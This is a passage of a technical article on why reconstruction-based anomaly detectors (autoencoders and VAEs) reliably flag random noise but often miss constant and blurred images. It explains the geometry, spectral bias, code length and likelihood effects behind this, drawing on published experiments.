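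The change from detection to failure is abrupt. With Gaussian noise, errors at a given amplitude vary by only about 2.6% from image to image, so the detector would flag nearly every image at $\sigma = 0.074$ and pass nearly every one at 0.070. Only the strength of the noise differs, and its pixels are just as independent of one another, and just as unlike a photograph, at 0.05 as at 0.289. A test set containing only full-range noise will not reveal this limit.

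The limit also depends on how well the model reconstructs normal images, because their errors set the threshold. For the plain autoencoder in *Pythae*, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.055 (14 brightness levels) has the same expected error as an average CIFAR-10 photograph. The VAE reconstructs photographs less accurately, so noise must reach a standard deviation of 0.13 (34 levels) to match their error. The VAE would therefore classify stronger noise as normal, even though both models discard the same share of the noise under the formula.

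### Why convolutional decoders favour smooth images

The decoder's architecture, as well as the bottleneck, makes noise hard to reproduce. Most image decoders are convolutional. They build an image by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of values and applying the same small filters at every position. Even before training, such networks produce smooth images more readily than noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that deep convolutional networks given random inputs tend to produce smooth outputs.

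Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, measured this preference with a network that had not been trained on any dataset. They started from random weights, gave the network a fixed random input, and used gradient descent to adjust the weights until the output matched a single target image. They did this separately for four targets: a natural image, the same image with noise added, the same image with its pixels shuffled, and white noise. The error fell much faster for the first two than for the shuffled image and the white noise. Shuffling changes only the positions of the pixels, so the slower fit to the shuffled image must come from their arrangement.

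The network could eventually reproduce noise too, but it needed many more steps. Ulyanov and colleagues used this delay to remove noise from pictures, by stopping before the network had time to fit it. On nine colour images with noise that had a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels, they stopped after 1,800 steps and got a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.22 decibels. That corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.0012, an eighth of the 0.0096 that the noise had added.

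Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, trace the effect to the enlarging step. Enlarging a grid usually means filling in new pixels by interpolating between old ones, which amounts to a fixed smoothing filter. They split an image into waves, from slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to rapid flicker between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). For a simple two-layer network, they prove that gradient descent fits each wave at its own rate. After $t$ steps, roughly a share

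$$(1 - r_i)^t$$

of wave $i$ remains to be fitted, where the rate $r_i$ depends on the filter and usually falls quickly as the frequency rises. If $r_i$ is 0.1 for a slow wave and 0.001 for a rapid one, then after 50 steps the network has fitted more than 99% of the first and about 5% of the second. Natural images have most of their energy in the slow waves, while white noise has equal energy in all of them, so noise takes much longer to fit.

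Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, likewise found that convolutional networks fit the low frequencies of an image first, so stopping early acts like a filter that removes fine detail. Outside image generation, *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that networks learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, even when the rapid parts have larger amplitudes. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes a later explanation that, for some architectures only, derives the different learning speeds from the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of training.

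This evidence applies to detectors only indirectly. In the experiment by Ulyanov and colleagues, gradient descent fits the weights to the image being tested, whereas an autoencoder used as a detector has fixed weights and processes each new image once. The bias toward smoothness can still affect which images its decoder learns to produce during training, but none of these experiments measures how much it adds to the error on noise.

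Fixed smoothing filters are probably not the main reason detectors catch noise. When Heckel and Soltanolkotabi replaced them with learned filters, the network fitted a test image only slightly faster than noise, and the advantage disappeared as they made the network larger. Yoon and colleagues' MNIST and ImageNet32 decoders enlarge the image with fixed rules, while their CIFAR-10 decoder uses only learned filters, yet the plain autoencoder scored 1.0 on noise with all three.

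## Why constant images are reconstructed well

A noise image and a random grey square have the same average energy (the sum of squared deviations from mid-grey), yet a detector trained on photographs flags the noise and accepts the square. The bottleneck of a linear autoencoder discards most of the noise's energy because that energy is spread over every direction. A grey square has all its energy in one direction, in which every pixel brightens by the same amount, so a linear autoencoder that has learned this direction reproduces the square almost perfectly. If it has not learned this direction, the square can be as hard to reconstruct as noise.

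### Zero error far from the training data

Suppose every training image has two pixels, which are nearly equal and lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and the average training image is (0.45, 0.45). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code learns the diagonal line on which both pixels are equal, which is the set of all constant two-pixel images. It reconstructs (0.6, 0.3) as (0.45, 0.45), with a mean squared error of 0.0225. It reconstructs (0.9, 0.9) exactly, although this image is brighter than any training image and three times as far from the average as (0.6, 0.3) is.

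*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* gives a general proof. It builds on the match between linear autoencoders and principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to work by Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp in 1988 and by Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik in 1989. Write the first $d$ principal components as the columns of a matrix $V$. They have unit length and are perpendicular to each other, so $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, and the projection $P$ in the reconstruction formula is $VV^\top$. Now take any point on the learned plane, $a = \mu + Vc$, where $\mu$ is the average training image and $c$ is any list of $d$ numbers. Its reconstruction is

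$$\hat{a} = \mu + VV^\top(Vc) = \mu + Vc = a,$$

so its error is zero. The encoder's own weights may be some mixture of the principal components, but the decoder then undoes the mixing and the result is the same. Bias terms do not change it either, because the best biases simply subtract the average image before encoding and add it back after decoding.

Nothing in this calculation limits the size of $c$. For a training image $x_i$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$, the line from $x_i$ to $\hat{x}_i$ is perpendicular to the plane, while the line from $\hat{x}_i$ to $a$ lies within it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

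$$\lVert a - x_i\rVert^2 = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2 + \lVert a - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2.$$

If $a$ starts at the edge of the region that the training images occupy on the plane and moves straight outwards, the last term grows without limit for every training image, while the error of $a$ stays at zero.

Pixel values are bounded, but a constant image can still be far from mid-grey. In a 32×32 colour image, the Euclidean distance from mid-grey is about 28 for pure white and about 16 for noise. If the flat direction lies in the plane, the white image still has a reconstruction error close to zero, unlike the noise image.

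*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) describes the same kind of failure in trained networks, for inputs that lie near the decoder manifold but whose codes are far from those of any training image. One autoencoder, trained only on handwritten zeros with a code of 16 numbers, reconstructed some other digits more accurately than at least 48% of the test zeros.

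Yamaç and colleagues prove that if a linear model reconstructs several groups of normal data exactly, it must also reconstruct every weighted sum of them. An anomaly that belongs to none of the groups but is a weighted sum of their members therefore gets zero error, a failure they call *join blindness*. Constant images can be such anomalies. Suppose the training set contains a photograph and a copy of it in which every pixel is 0.2 brighter. A linear model that reproduces both exactly must also reproduce their difference, which is a constant image, and every multiple of that difference.

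### Brightness as a learned direction

The proof applies to constant images only if they lie on or near the learned plane, which depends on how the training images vary.

In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) calculated the principal components of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each cropped to its labelled object and shrunk to 40 pixels square (4,800 values per image). The first component runs from dark images to bright ones and explains about 24% of the variance. The second separates dark objects on bright backgrounds from bright objects on dark ones. The third contrasts the top of the image with the bottom, the fourth contrasts orange with sky blue, and the fifth contrasts left with right. These five components out of 4,800 explain about 40% of the variance, and most of the later ones describe progressively finer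 detail.

This order also appears outside ImageNet. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) shows that the principal components of 400,000 small patches from natural images look like waves. The usual explanation is that the statistics of such patches are about the same at every position, which makes the principal components approximately sine waves. A flat image is the wave with zero frequency. The components are exact sine waves only in the limit of very large images, and photographs centred on an object don't have the same statistics everywhere, so a real first component need not be perfectly flat. If it is slightly brighter in the middle, the model can correct for this with other low-frequency components, such as the one that contrasts an object with its background.

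Let $\rho$ be the share of the flat direction's energy that falls outside the learned subspace. If the average training image is an even grey, a constant image that differs from it by $g$ has the error

$$e = \rho\, g^2.$$

If a constant image's grey level is 0.3 from the mean and $\rho = 1\%$, its reconstruction error is $0.01 \times 0.09 = 0.0009$. The plain autoencoder of Chadebec and colleagues had an average error of 0.0028 on CIFAR-10 photographs, about three times as much. Noise has an error of about 0.080.

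The table shows how the error depends on $\rho$. It assumes a mean of 0.5 and the same illustrative threshold of 0.005 as before.

| Share of flat direction outside the subspace | Error of a grey 0.3 from the mean | Average error over all greys | Share of grey levels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | None |
| 2% | 0.0018 | 0.0017 | None, with black and white borderline |
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0042 | 37% |
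| 20% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 68% |
| 96% | 0.086 | 0.080 | 86% |

The last row shows the values expected for 128 randomly chosen directions. With such directions, grey squares would have the same average error as noise, and the detector would catch most of them. Training therefore makes constant images hard to detect but hardly changes the error on noise.

The variances that Alsallakh and colleagues report do not determine $\rho$, since a component can explain a lot of variance without being exactly flat, but the detection scores give a rough idea of its size. The average error over all greys is $\rho/12$, which is below 0.0028 only if $\rho$ is less than about 3.4%. Yoon and colleagues found that almost every grey square had a smaller error than almost every CIFAR-10 photograph, so if their autoencoder behaved like a linear one with similar errors on photographs, $\rho$ must have been well below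 3.4%. Their networks were nonlinear, but nonlinear networks can extrapolate in a similar way. Yoon and colleagues also note that simple images tend to lie on the decoder manifold.

### Flat colours

Flat-colour images span only three of the 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour channel. A code of 128 numbers has room for all three, but a linear model will include them only if the training images vary enough along them.

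Photographs vary much more in brightness than in colour. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) applies PCA to the simulated responses of the eye's three types of cone cell to natural scenes. The first component adds all three responses together, so it measures brightness, and it has much more variance than either of the other two, which measure colour. The second component is the difference between the response of the short-wavelength cones and the responses of the other two types, and the third is the difference between those two types.

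The same imbalance appears in the whole images that Alsallakh and colleagues studied. In ImageNet objects, the orange–blue contrast explains 3.3% of the variance, while the green–violet contrast ranks twelfth and explains only 1.24%. In Places365, which contains full scenes, the orange–blue contrast is mixed into four of the first 15 components, and the green–violet contrast appears in none of them. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of scenes dominated by violet. A linear autoencoder with a short code would therefore reproduce a grey square better than a green or violet one.

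Pure green has channel values of 0, 1 and 0. These deviate from mid-grey by −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so pure green is as far from mid-grey as black or white. But only a ninth of the energy in these deviations is a change in brightness, and the other eight ninths lie along the green–violet direction. If the model loses 5% of the energy in that direction, pure green has an error of at least 0.011, which is above an alarm threshold of 0.005. If the model loses 1% of the energy in the flat grey direction, black has an error of 0.0025 and passes.

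This would help explain why coloured constant images got such widely varying scores from Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, and why Yoon and colleagues' grey-only test set gave a much lower AUROC. The explanation is only partial, because Xiao and colleagues scored images by likelihood and used a non-linear network.

### Training sets with black borders

Unlike the VAEs trained on photographs, the one that Xiao and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST detected most constant images. The geometry of the linear model suggests a reason. Fashion-MNIST images have a black background, so the pixels near the edge of the frame are almost always black, and brightness varies mainly inside the outline of the garment. The model learns to brighten a garment-shaped region but not the border, so it would reconstruct a bright constant image poorly.

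For a pixel that is black in every training image, this follows exactly. Its variance is zero, so it has zero weight in every principal component that explains any variance. The average image is also black there, so the model outputs black at that pixel for any input. If a share $b$ of the pixels is always black, a constant image of brightness $c$ has an error of at least

$$e \geq b\,c^2,$$

even if the model reproduces all the other pixels perfectly. A black frame two pixels wide covers about 23% of a 32-pixel image. A mid-grey constant then has an error of at least 0.059, more than ten times the threshold of 0.005. Only constants darker than about 0.15 could pass. In a real dataset the odd sleeve or shoe reaches the edge, so border pixels are not always black. But a pixel's weight in a component can't exceed the pixel's standard deviation divided by that of the component, so a pixel that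 rarely lights up still has little weight in the strongest components.

The black-border explanation is an inference, but it fits the scores across training sets. MNIST digits also sit on a black background, and Yoon and colleagues' MNIST autoencoder scored 0.934 on constant images. Pictures in CIFAR-10, ImageNet32 and SVHN fill the frame, and no VAE or plain autoencoder that the two groups trained on these sets scored above 0.258 in the main experiments.

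Some of the difference may arise because clothes and digits are easier to reconstruct than photographs, which would keep their errors low and make constant images stand out. But SVHN's house numbers are also fairly simple images, with large smooth areas, and the VAE trained on them still scored only 0.213. For this argument, the main difference between SVHN and Fashion-MNIST is that SVHN images have no fixed black border.

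Published reconstructions offer only a limited check. Xiao and colleagues show that their Fashion-MNIST VAE reproduces MNIST digits surprisingly well, as expected from the geometry, since digits have the same black surroundings as clothes. But they do not show how the VAE reconstructs a constant image. A more direct test would compare a fully grey image with a grey square inside a black frame. If the border is responsible for the error, the framed square should have a much smaller error at the same brightness.

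A black border in the training images may also help models without a bottleneck detect constant images. Yoon and colleagues trained such models on MNIST and found AUROCs on constant images of 1.0 for Glow and IGEBM and 0.982 for a PixelCNN. But the Glow model that Xiao and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST gave constant images a higher likelihood than images of clothes, so a black border is not enough for every kind of model.

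### Black images and weak inputs

Black borders in the training images do not help detect the darkest constant images, which is why the MNIST autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues could reproduce an entirely black image. If its reconstruction were black for every constant input, a constant image of brightness $c$ would have an error of $c^2$. The AUROC of 0.934 would then mean that only the darkest 7% or so of grey levels have a lower error than a typical digit, whose error would be about 0.004.

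Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, points out that some networks always reproduce an all-zero image. In a network without bias terms, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and any matrix times zero is zero. ReLU units also leave zero unchanged. The encoder and decoder therefore output only zeros, and the error is exactly zero whatever the network has learned. The all-zero image is black if zero stands for black, mid-grey if pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the average image if the average has been subtracted from the inputs.

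Zhou's argument does not explain why the autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues reconstructs a black image well. Its convolutional layers have bias terms, and its decoder ends in a sigmoid, which turns zero into 0.5. Even without the biases, an input of zeros would come out mid-grey. The autoencoder must have learned to output black, which is unsurprising because most of the area of every training image is black.

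Zhou also derives a limit on the error that applies when a network does have biases. While the same units stay active, the output of a ReLU autoencoder is $\Gamma x + B$, where the matrix $\Gamma$ combines the weights of all the layers and the vector $B$ combines their biases. The distance between an input and its reconstruction then satisfies

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert \leq \lVert I - \Gamma\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert + \lVert B\rVert.$$

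The norm $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the input vector, so it is small for dark images. As the input shrinks towards zero, the upper bound on the reconstruction error falls to $\lVert B\rVert$. Zhou concludes that inputs with small norms tend to have small errors. The bound applies to the distance between the input and its reconstruction, and the mean squared error is that distance squared, divided by the number of pixel values. With no biases and $\lVert I - \Gamma\rVert = 1$, the mean squared error is at most 0.0025 for a constant image of brightness 0.05 and at most 0.25 for one of brightness 0.5.

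But an input with a high limit can still have a low error. The proof for linear models shows that an input of any size can have zero error if it lies in the right direction. The limit is also loose. Because of the bottleneck, $\Gamma$ must map at least one direction to zero, so $\lVert I - \Gamma\rVert$ cannot be less than 1. The limit is therefore never lower than the error of a model that outputs black for everything, which makes it useful for very dark images but much less informative for ordinary ones.

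Zhou's experiments used feature vectors from the second-to-last layer of an image classifier rather than pixels. This layer tends to produce smaller values for unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, a detector based on plain reconstruction distance had an AUROC of 0.075 on crops of LSUN scenes and 0.367 on crops from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Dividing the distance by the norm of the input raised these to 0.981 and 0.986, which suggests that small norms caused much of the failure. Plain distance scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on images that had been shrunk instead of cropped, so the ranking was not inverted on every test set.

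The MNIST autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues did worse on digits with one half blacked out than on images joined from two different digits. They attribute its weakness on both sets to its ability to rebuild each part of an image separately. But blacking out half a digit also removes about half of its energy, which could account for some of the difference between the two sets.

Small norms cannot explain why detectors trained on photographs miss constant images. Yoon and colleagues drew the grey levels of their constant images evenly from black to white, so half were brighter than mid-grey, and a white image has the largest possible norm. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder's AUROC on these images was 0.006, which is possible only if it reconstructed nearly all the bright ones well too.

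## How bottleneck size and architecture change both errors

Changing the code length does not make a detector trained on photographs catch constant images. The first thing a linear autoencoder's code captures is roughly an image's overall brightness, so even a very short code can reproduce constant images better than photographs. Noise is easy to detect at almost any code length. Non-linear networks are more flexible, but they can also reconstruct outliers, even with a code of two numbers.

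### From one number to a complete copy

When a linear autoencoder is trained on 32×32 colour photographs, each number added to its code captures the next principal component, in order of how much the photographs vary along it. The first component is brightness. If brightness explained about 24% of the variance in CIFAR-10, as it does in the ImageNet objects of Alsallakh and colleagues, a one-number code would cut the average error on photographs from about 0.06 to 0.046. If this component captured about half of the flat direction, $\rho$ would be about 0.5 and the average error on constant images, $\rho/12$, would be about 0.042, already lower than the error on photographs.

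Later components add detail that photographs have and constant images lack, so the error on photographs keeps falling, quickly at first and then slowly. The error on noise falls by the same small amount, $\sigma^2/n$, with each number added to the code. A code of 1,536 numbers, half the size of the image, still leaves a noise error of 0.042.

Noise remains detectable well beyond that length. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the photographs along component $j$, and suppose the average photograph is mid-grey. For a code of $d$ numbers, the two average errors have the ratio

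$$\frac{\text{error on noise}}{\text{error on photographs}} = \frac{\sigma^2\,(n-d)}{\sum_{j>d}\lambda_j}.$$

This ratio is $\sigma^2$ divided by the average variance of the components that the code leaves out. A longer code leaves out only the weakest components, so the ratio never falls as $d$ grows. When $d$ reaches $n$, the model copies every image, so all errors are zero and the AUROC is 0.5 on any test set.

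Code length matters more for outliers that resemble the training data. Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders on every MNIST digit except 9 and tested them on 9s. The AUROC was 0.626 with a code of two numbers, peaked at 0.825 with eight, dropped to 0.506 with 64, and was 0.556 with 256. They suspect that a longer code spreads the description of an image over more features, which the decoder can recombine into shapes absent from the training set.

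### A code longer than the input

In the eight-cluster experiment, where a three-number code let a plain autoencoder copy almost every point in the plane, Yoon and colleagues also trained a VAE with the same layers. To compare the two, they converted the autoencoder's reconstruction error $e(x)$ into a probability density proportional to $\exp(-e(x)/T)$, where $T$ is a fitted scale, and normalised it over an 8-by-8 square. An autoencoder that copied every point perfectly would have zero error everywhere, so its density would be 1/64 throughout the square and would give no information about where the clusters are.

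The plain autoencoder came close to copying everything, but the VAE did not, even with a code of the same length. The VAE's KL term penalises very precise codes, so a longer code does not necessarily carry more information.

The number of values in a code is therefore a crude measure of its capacity. As *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (2026) points out, a real-valued code of any length can in principle carry unlimited information. For example, the single number 0.3872 can store both 0.37 and 0.82 by alternating their digits. A continuous network can only approximate such a scheme, but a short code does not rule out that approximation. Some architectures also have skip connections, which carry the output of an early layer directly to a late one, bypassing the code. According to the same paper, designers of medical anomaly detectors shorten the code, remove skip connections or use fewer layers,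 and then tune these choices for each dataset.

### The dispute over the identical shortcut

Zhiyuan You and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an autoencoder can learn to copy its input unchanged, an "identical shortcut" that lets it reconstruct normal and abnormal inputs equally well. Two other groups made similar proposals in 2023. Roel Bouman and Tom Heskes review this work in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*.

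Yu Cai, Hao Chen and Kwang-Ting Cheng call this explanation erroneous in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024), because it overlooks the length of the code. Suppose the layer just before the code outputs $D$ numbers and the code has $d$. They argue that the autoencoder cannot learn to copy its input if

$$d < \frac{D}{2}.$$

Their proof relies on the data processing inequality, an information theory theorem implying that later layers cannot restore information the code has lost. The network could therefore copy every input only if the code preserved everything about each one.

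But a detector can fail without copying every input if it reconstructs the outliers it is given. In the MNIST network of Yoon and colleagues, the layer before the code outputs 1,024 numbers, so the limit is 512. All eight code lengths they tried were below that limit, yet the detector performed at chance level on 9s with a code length of 64.

Cai and colleagues' argument also doesn't determine which code length below the limit works best. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of anomaly detectors for medical images, found that adjusting the code length was the most effective way to control an autoencoder's code. It also notes that researchers still find the best length from test results, which requires examples of the anomalies. In theory, the information in the code should match the information in the normal data, but the work that derived this rule gave no way to measure that amount.

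A code length chosen using one kind of anomaly may also be wrong for another. When Yoon and colleagues compared methods on held-out digits, they chose each model's code length by how well the model detected constant grey images. The plain autoencoder they selected scored 0.537 on 9s, far below the 0.825 reached with an eight-number code in their separate test of code lengths.

### Outliers with a two-number code

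Bouman and Heskes tested the shortcut explanation with a convolutional autoencoder whose code had only two numbers, far too few for copying. They used two layers in the encoder and two in the decoder, and trained the model on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. Because the code was so short, they could search it using a grid of points. They decoded each point into an image, ran that image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error.

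On this map, the 4s and 5s formed separate groups with the 7s between them. The error generally rose with distance from the training digits, steeply towards the right and slowly in other directions. But the error was low around (−4.2, −5.2), outside the region of the training digits. The image decoded from this point had some features of the training digits but did not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high.

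These figures are probably sums over the 784 pixels, which would make the lowest training error about 0.011 per pixel. They cannot be averages, because pixel values here lie between 0 and 1, so the average error cannot exceed 1. The ratio is the same whether the errors are summed or averaged.

A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, had a very small area of low error where the two classes met. The image decoded from the code (0.535, −0.353) mixed features of a 0 and a 1. Its error was 0.022, while the lowest error on any training image was 1.61. A third area, at the edge of the 1s, contained few training codes but was harmless, because the decoded image was a slanted 1, which a detector should accept.

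The method partly explains the size of these gaps. An image generated by the decoder lies on the decoder manifold, so its error is close to zero whenever the encoder maps it back to the same code. Real digits contain details that a two-number code cannot capture, so even the best-reconstructed digit has a sizeable error. The experiment therefore proves that badly shaped outliers with tiny errors exist, but it does not measure how often a detector would encounter one. It also did not include noise or constant images.

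Bouman and Heskes tried several combinations of digits, and whether they found outliers of this kind depended on the digits and on the random seed that set the initial weights. In some runs, an area of low error disappeared after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and reappeared after the next. Someone with only normal data therefore cannot tell whether the finished network will miss future anomalies.

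The experiment is consistent with the proof that a short code prevents complete copying, but it shows that preventing complete copying is not enough to avoid detection failures. A shortcut may still explain failures in networks with long codes or skip connections, but it cannot explain the failures on these outliers.

Zhou argues that the unused part of the code space is risky because training only ensures a large error for outliers whose codes fall among those of normal images. The decoder turns such a code into something like a normal image, which differs from the outlier. There is no such guarantee for codes elsewhere, such as the point (−4.2, −5.2). Zhou therefore adds a penalty that confines codes to a compact region, which normal images then mostly fill. But if the ​penalty is too strong, the code can no longer describe normal images accurately. In Zhou's tests on classifier features,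 a detector with a single decoder first improved as the penalty was relaxed and then quickly got worse. It is also unclear whether such a penalty would remove the mixture of 0 and 1, whose code lay between the two classes.

### Why ReLU networks extrapolate

The type of unit in the network affects how far from the training data it can reconstruct. Suppose all normal points have two equal coordinates and lie near the origin. A small ReLU autoencoder can encode a point as

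$$h = \max\left(0,\ \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1\right)$$

and decode it as $(h-1,\ h-1)$. It reproduces the normal points exactly. It also reproduces (9, 9), because the unit is still active there and the calculation is still linear. At (−9, −9) the unit is off and the output is (−1, −1), so the error is large. Bouman and Heskes use an example of this kind to show that the failure they proved for linear autoencoders can also occur in non-linear ones.

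In larger ReLU networks, the set of active units varies across the training data. Beyond the edge of the data, the set may stop changing, and the network then continues as a single linear function. In experiments on two-dimensional data, Bouman and Heskes found areas of nearly perfect reconstruction well outside the training data, both for a single round cluster and for points along a curve. For the round cluster, the error in that area was lower than in much of the region containing normal points.

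A sigmoid unit flattens out for large positive and large negative inputs, so far from the data the output of a sigmoid network stops following the input and the error grows. With one cluster, a sigmoid autoencoder reconstructed well along the length of the cluster and no further. With two clusters, it also reconstructed a strip between them, with lower error than for many normal points. Sigmoid units thus reduced extrapolation but still allowed reconstruction between clusters. They also make deep networks hard to train, because the signal that adjusts the weights shrinks as it passes back through many flat regions.

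Most image autoencoders use ReLU units inside and a sigmoid only at the output, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The sigmoid output does little to prevent an autoencoder from reconstructing a grey image, since every grey level lies within that range. Bouman and Heskes compared ReLU and sigmoid units only on points in the plane, so it is not known whether an autoencoder with only sigmoid units would detect very dark or very bright constant images.

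### What the groups in the data share

Yamaç and colleagues give a geometric account of codes that are too long and codes that are too short. They treat normal data as several groups, such as the digits 4, 5 and 7, and approximate each group locally by a flat subspace. They then define three sets:

- The *union* contains every point that belongs to at least one group.
- The *join* contains every weighted sum of points from the groups.
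- The *meet* contains only the points that all the groups share.

The meet lies inside the union, which lies inside the join. If a model always returns the nearest point in its learned set, its error is the distance to that set. A model that learns the join has join blindness, while one that learns only the meet produces large errors on normal images. The union is the best target because it contains all normal data and leaves every other point as far away as possible. A linear model cannot learn the union alone unless the union is a flat subspace.

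They checked this with two groups of points whose join is a plane.

| Model | Error on normal points | Error on anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two-number code (learns the join) | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| ReLU, two-number code (approximates the union) | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
| Linear, one-number code (too short) | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

The first two models have codes of the same length, so the difference comes from the ReLU units. Non-linearity helped here, but in Bouman and Heskes's experiments it did not prevent reconstruction outside the data.

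The account also predicts what a short code keeps. Suppose $M$ groups are equally common, with variance $\sigma_W^2$ along each direction they share and $\sigma_C^2$ along each direction specific to one group. Only one image in $M$ varies along a given specific direction, so its variance over the whole dataset is $\sigma_C^2/M$. If the specific directions of different groups are perpendicular, a linear autoencoder keeps the shared directions first whenever

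$$\sigma_W^2 > \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M}.$$

With ten groups, the code keeps a shared direction before group-specific ones, even if each group varies five times as much along its own directions. Brightness is plausibly a shared direction in photographs, since pictures of both dogs and trucks can be light or dark. Shortening the code would then remove what distinguishes dogs from trucks before it removed brightness, so photographs would become harder to reconstruct while constant images stayed easy.

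A code that is too short can also make ordinary anomalies harder to detect. When Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and lengthened the code from two numbers to nine, the AUROC on the other digits rose from 0.866 to 0.893.

### Errors in the image and errors in the code

A single AUROC for all the other digits hides large differences between them. To study these, Yamaç and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the codes produced by the first. It learned to reproduce the codes of normal digits and to correct deliberately disturbed codes. For each test image, they measured an image error between the original and the final reconstruction, and a code error between the first autoencoder's code and the second one's version of it. They set the thresholds so that the two tests together raised false alarms on about 5% of normal digits.

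| Digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by code error | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 44.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 87.0% |

The features that make an 8 abnormal lie mostly outside the set of images that the first autoencoder can produce. The encoder discards them and gives the 8 a code like that of a 5, so the image error is large and the code error is small. A 1 lies close to the join of 4, 5 and 7, so the first autoencoder reproduces it well. Its code still differs from those of normal digits, and the second autoencoder often changes it into a code like that of a 7. A detector that used only the image error would have missed about four in five of the detected 1s.

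Most 9s went undetected by both tests. Yoon and colleagues note that a 4 and a 7 laid over each other look much like a 9, which would explain the small image error. The small code error suggests that many 9s are also close to individual normal digits, such as a 4 with a closed top.

Noise should behave like the 8s, because the bottleneck discards most of it, which raises the image error. A constant image that lies on the decoder manifold should behave more like the 1s, with a small image error and possibly an unusual code. This is a prediction, since Yamaç and colleagues did not test constant images.

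### Two architectures on blurred photographs

They did test blurred photographs, which resemble constant images in having little fine detail. They trained a plain autoencoder and a much larger VAE on 8,693 sharp photographs. The plain autoencoder copied its input almost exactly. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio was 63.0 decibels on sharp video frames, equivalent to a typical error of less than a fifth of one brightness level, and 62.7 under the strongest blur. Its AUROC averaged only 0.568 over seven sets of blurred images, but was 1.000 on 24 photographs with added noise, as the ratio of errors in the linear model would suggest. A perfect score on noise therefore does not rule out that a model copies its input almost exactly.

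The VAE's AUROC was 0.998 on the noisy photographs but 0.133 on the blurred ones, meaning that it usually ranked blurred photographs as less anomalous than sharp ones. It reconstructed sharp frames at 27.6 decibels and the most strongly blurred frames at 37.0, so its squared error on the blurred frames was about a ninth as large. On 200 frames at each blur level, the AUROC fell from 0.355 at the weakest blur to 0.053 at the second strongest. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's regularisation, which makes it lose detail in sharp images and can favour slow changes in brightness. The two models differed in size as well as in training objective, so comparing them does not show that regularisation was the cause.

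## How the VAE's likelihood adds its own bias on flat images

A detector that uses squared error gives a score of zero to every image it reproduces exactly. With a VAE's likelihood, two exactly reproduced images can get different scores, because the reconstruction term depends on the probability distribution the decoder uses for each pixel. Some common distributions give a perfectly reproduced black pixel a better score than a perfectly reproduced grey one.

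### Grey pixels under the Bernoulli distribution

Many VAEs for greyscale images use the Bernoulli distribution, which describes an event with two outcomes, here black (0) and white (1). For each pixel $x_i$ the decoder outputs a number $\hat{x}_i$ between 0 and 1, and the cost of the image is the binary cross-entropy:

$$-\log p_\theta(x \mid z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big[x_i\log\hat{x}_i + (1-x_i)\log(1-\hat{x}_i)\big]$$

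If the reconstruction is perfect, a black pixel has a negative log-likelihood of 0 nats and a mid-grey pixel has one of $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ nats. A perfectly reconstructed mid-grey image of 28 by 28 pixels therefore has a negative log-likelihood of about 543 nats. For an entirely black image reconstructed as 0.4 grey, the total is only about 400 nats, although the mean squared error is 0.16.

Moderate errors barely change the negative log-likelihood of a grey pixel. Reconstructing mid-grey (0.5) as 0.6 adds 0.02 nats to the minimum of 0.693, while the squared error rises from zero to 0.01, twice the illustrative threshold of 0.005.

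The cross-entropy can even give noise and a constant image the same score. If the decoder outputs 0.5 everywhere, both logarithms equal $\log 0.5$ and every pixel adds 0.693 nats, whatever its value. A noise image reconstructed as flat mid-grey then scores 543 nats, the same as a mid-grey constant image reconstructed perfectly. Any threshold on the cross-entropy would flag both images or neither, although the squared error is about 0.083 for the noise and 0 for the constant image.

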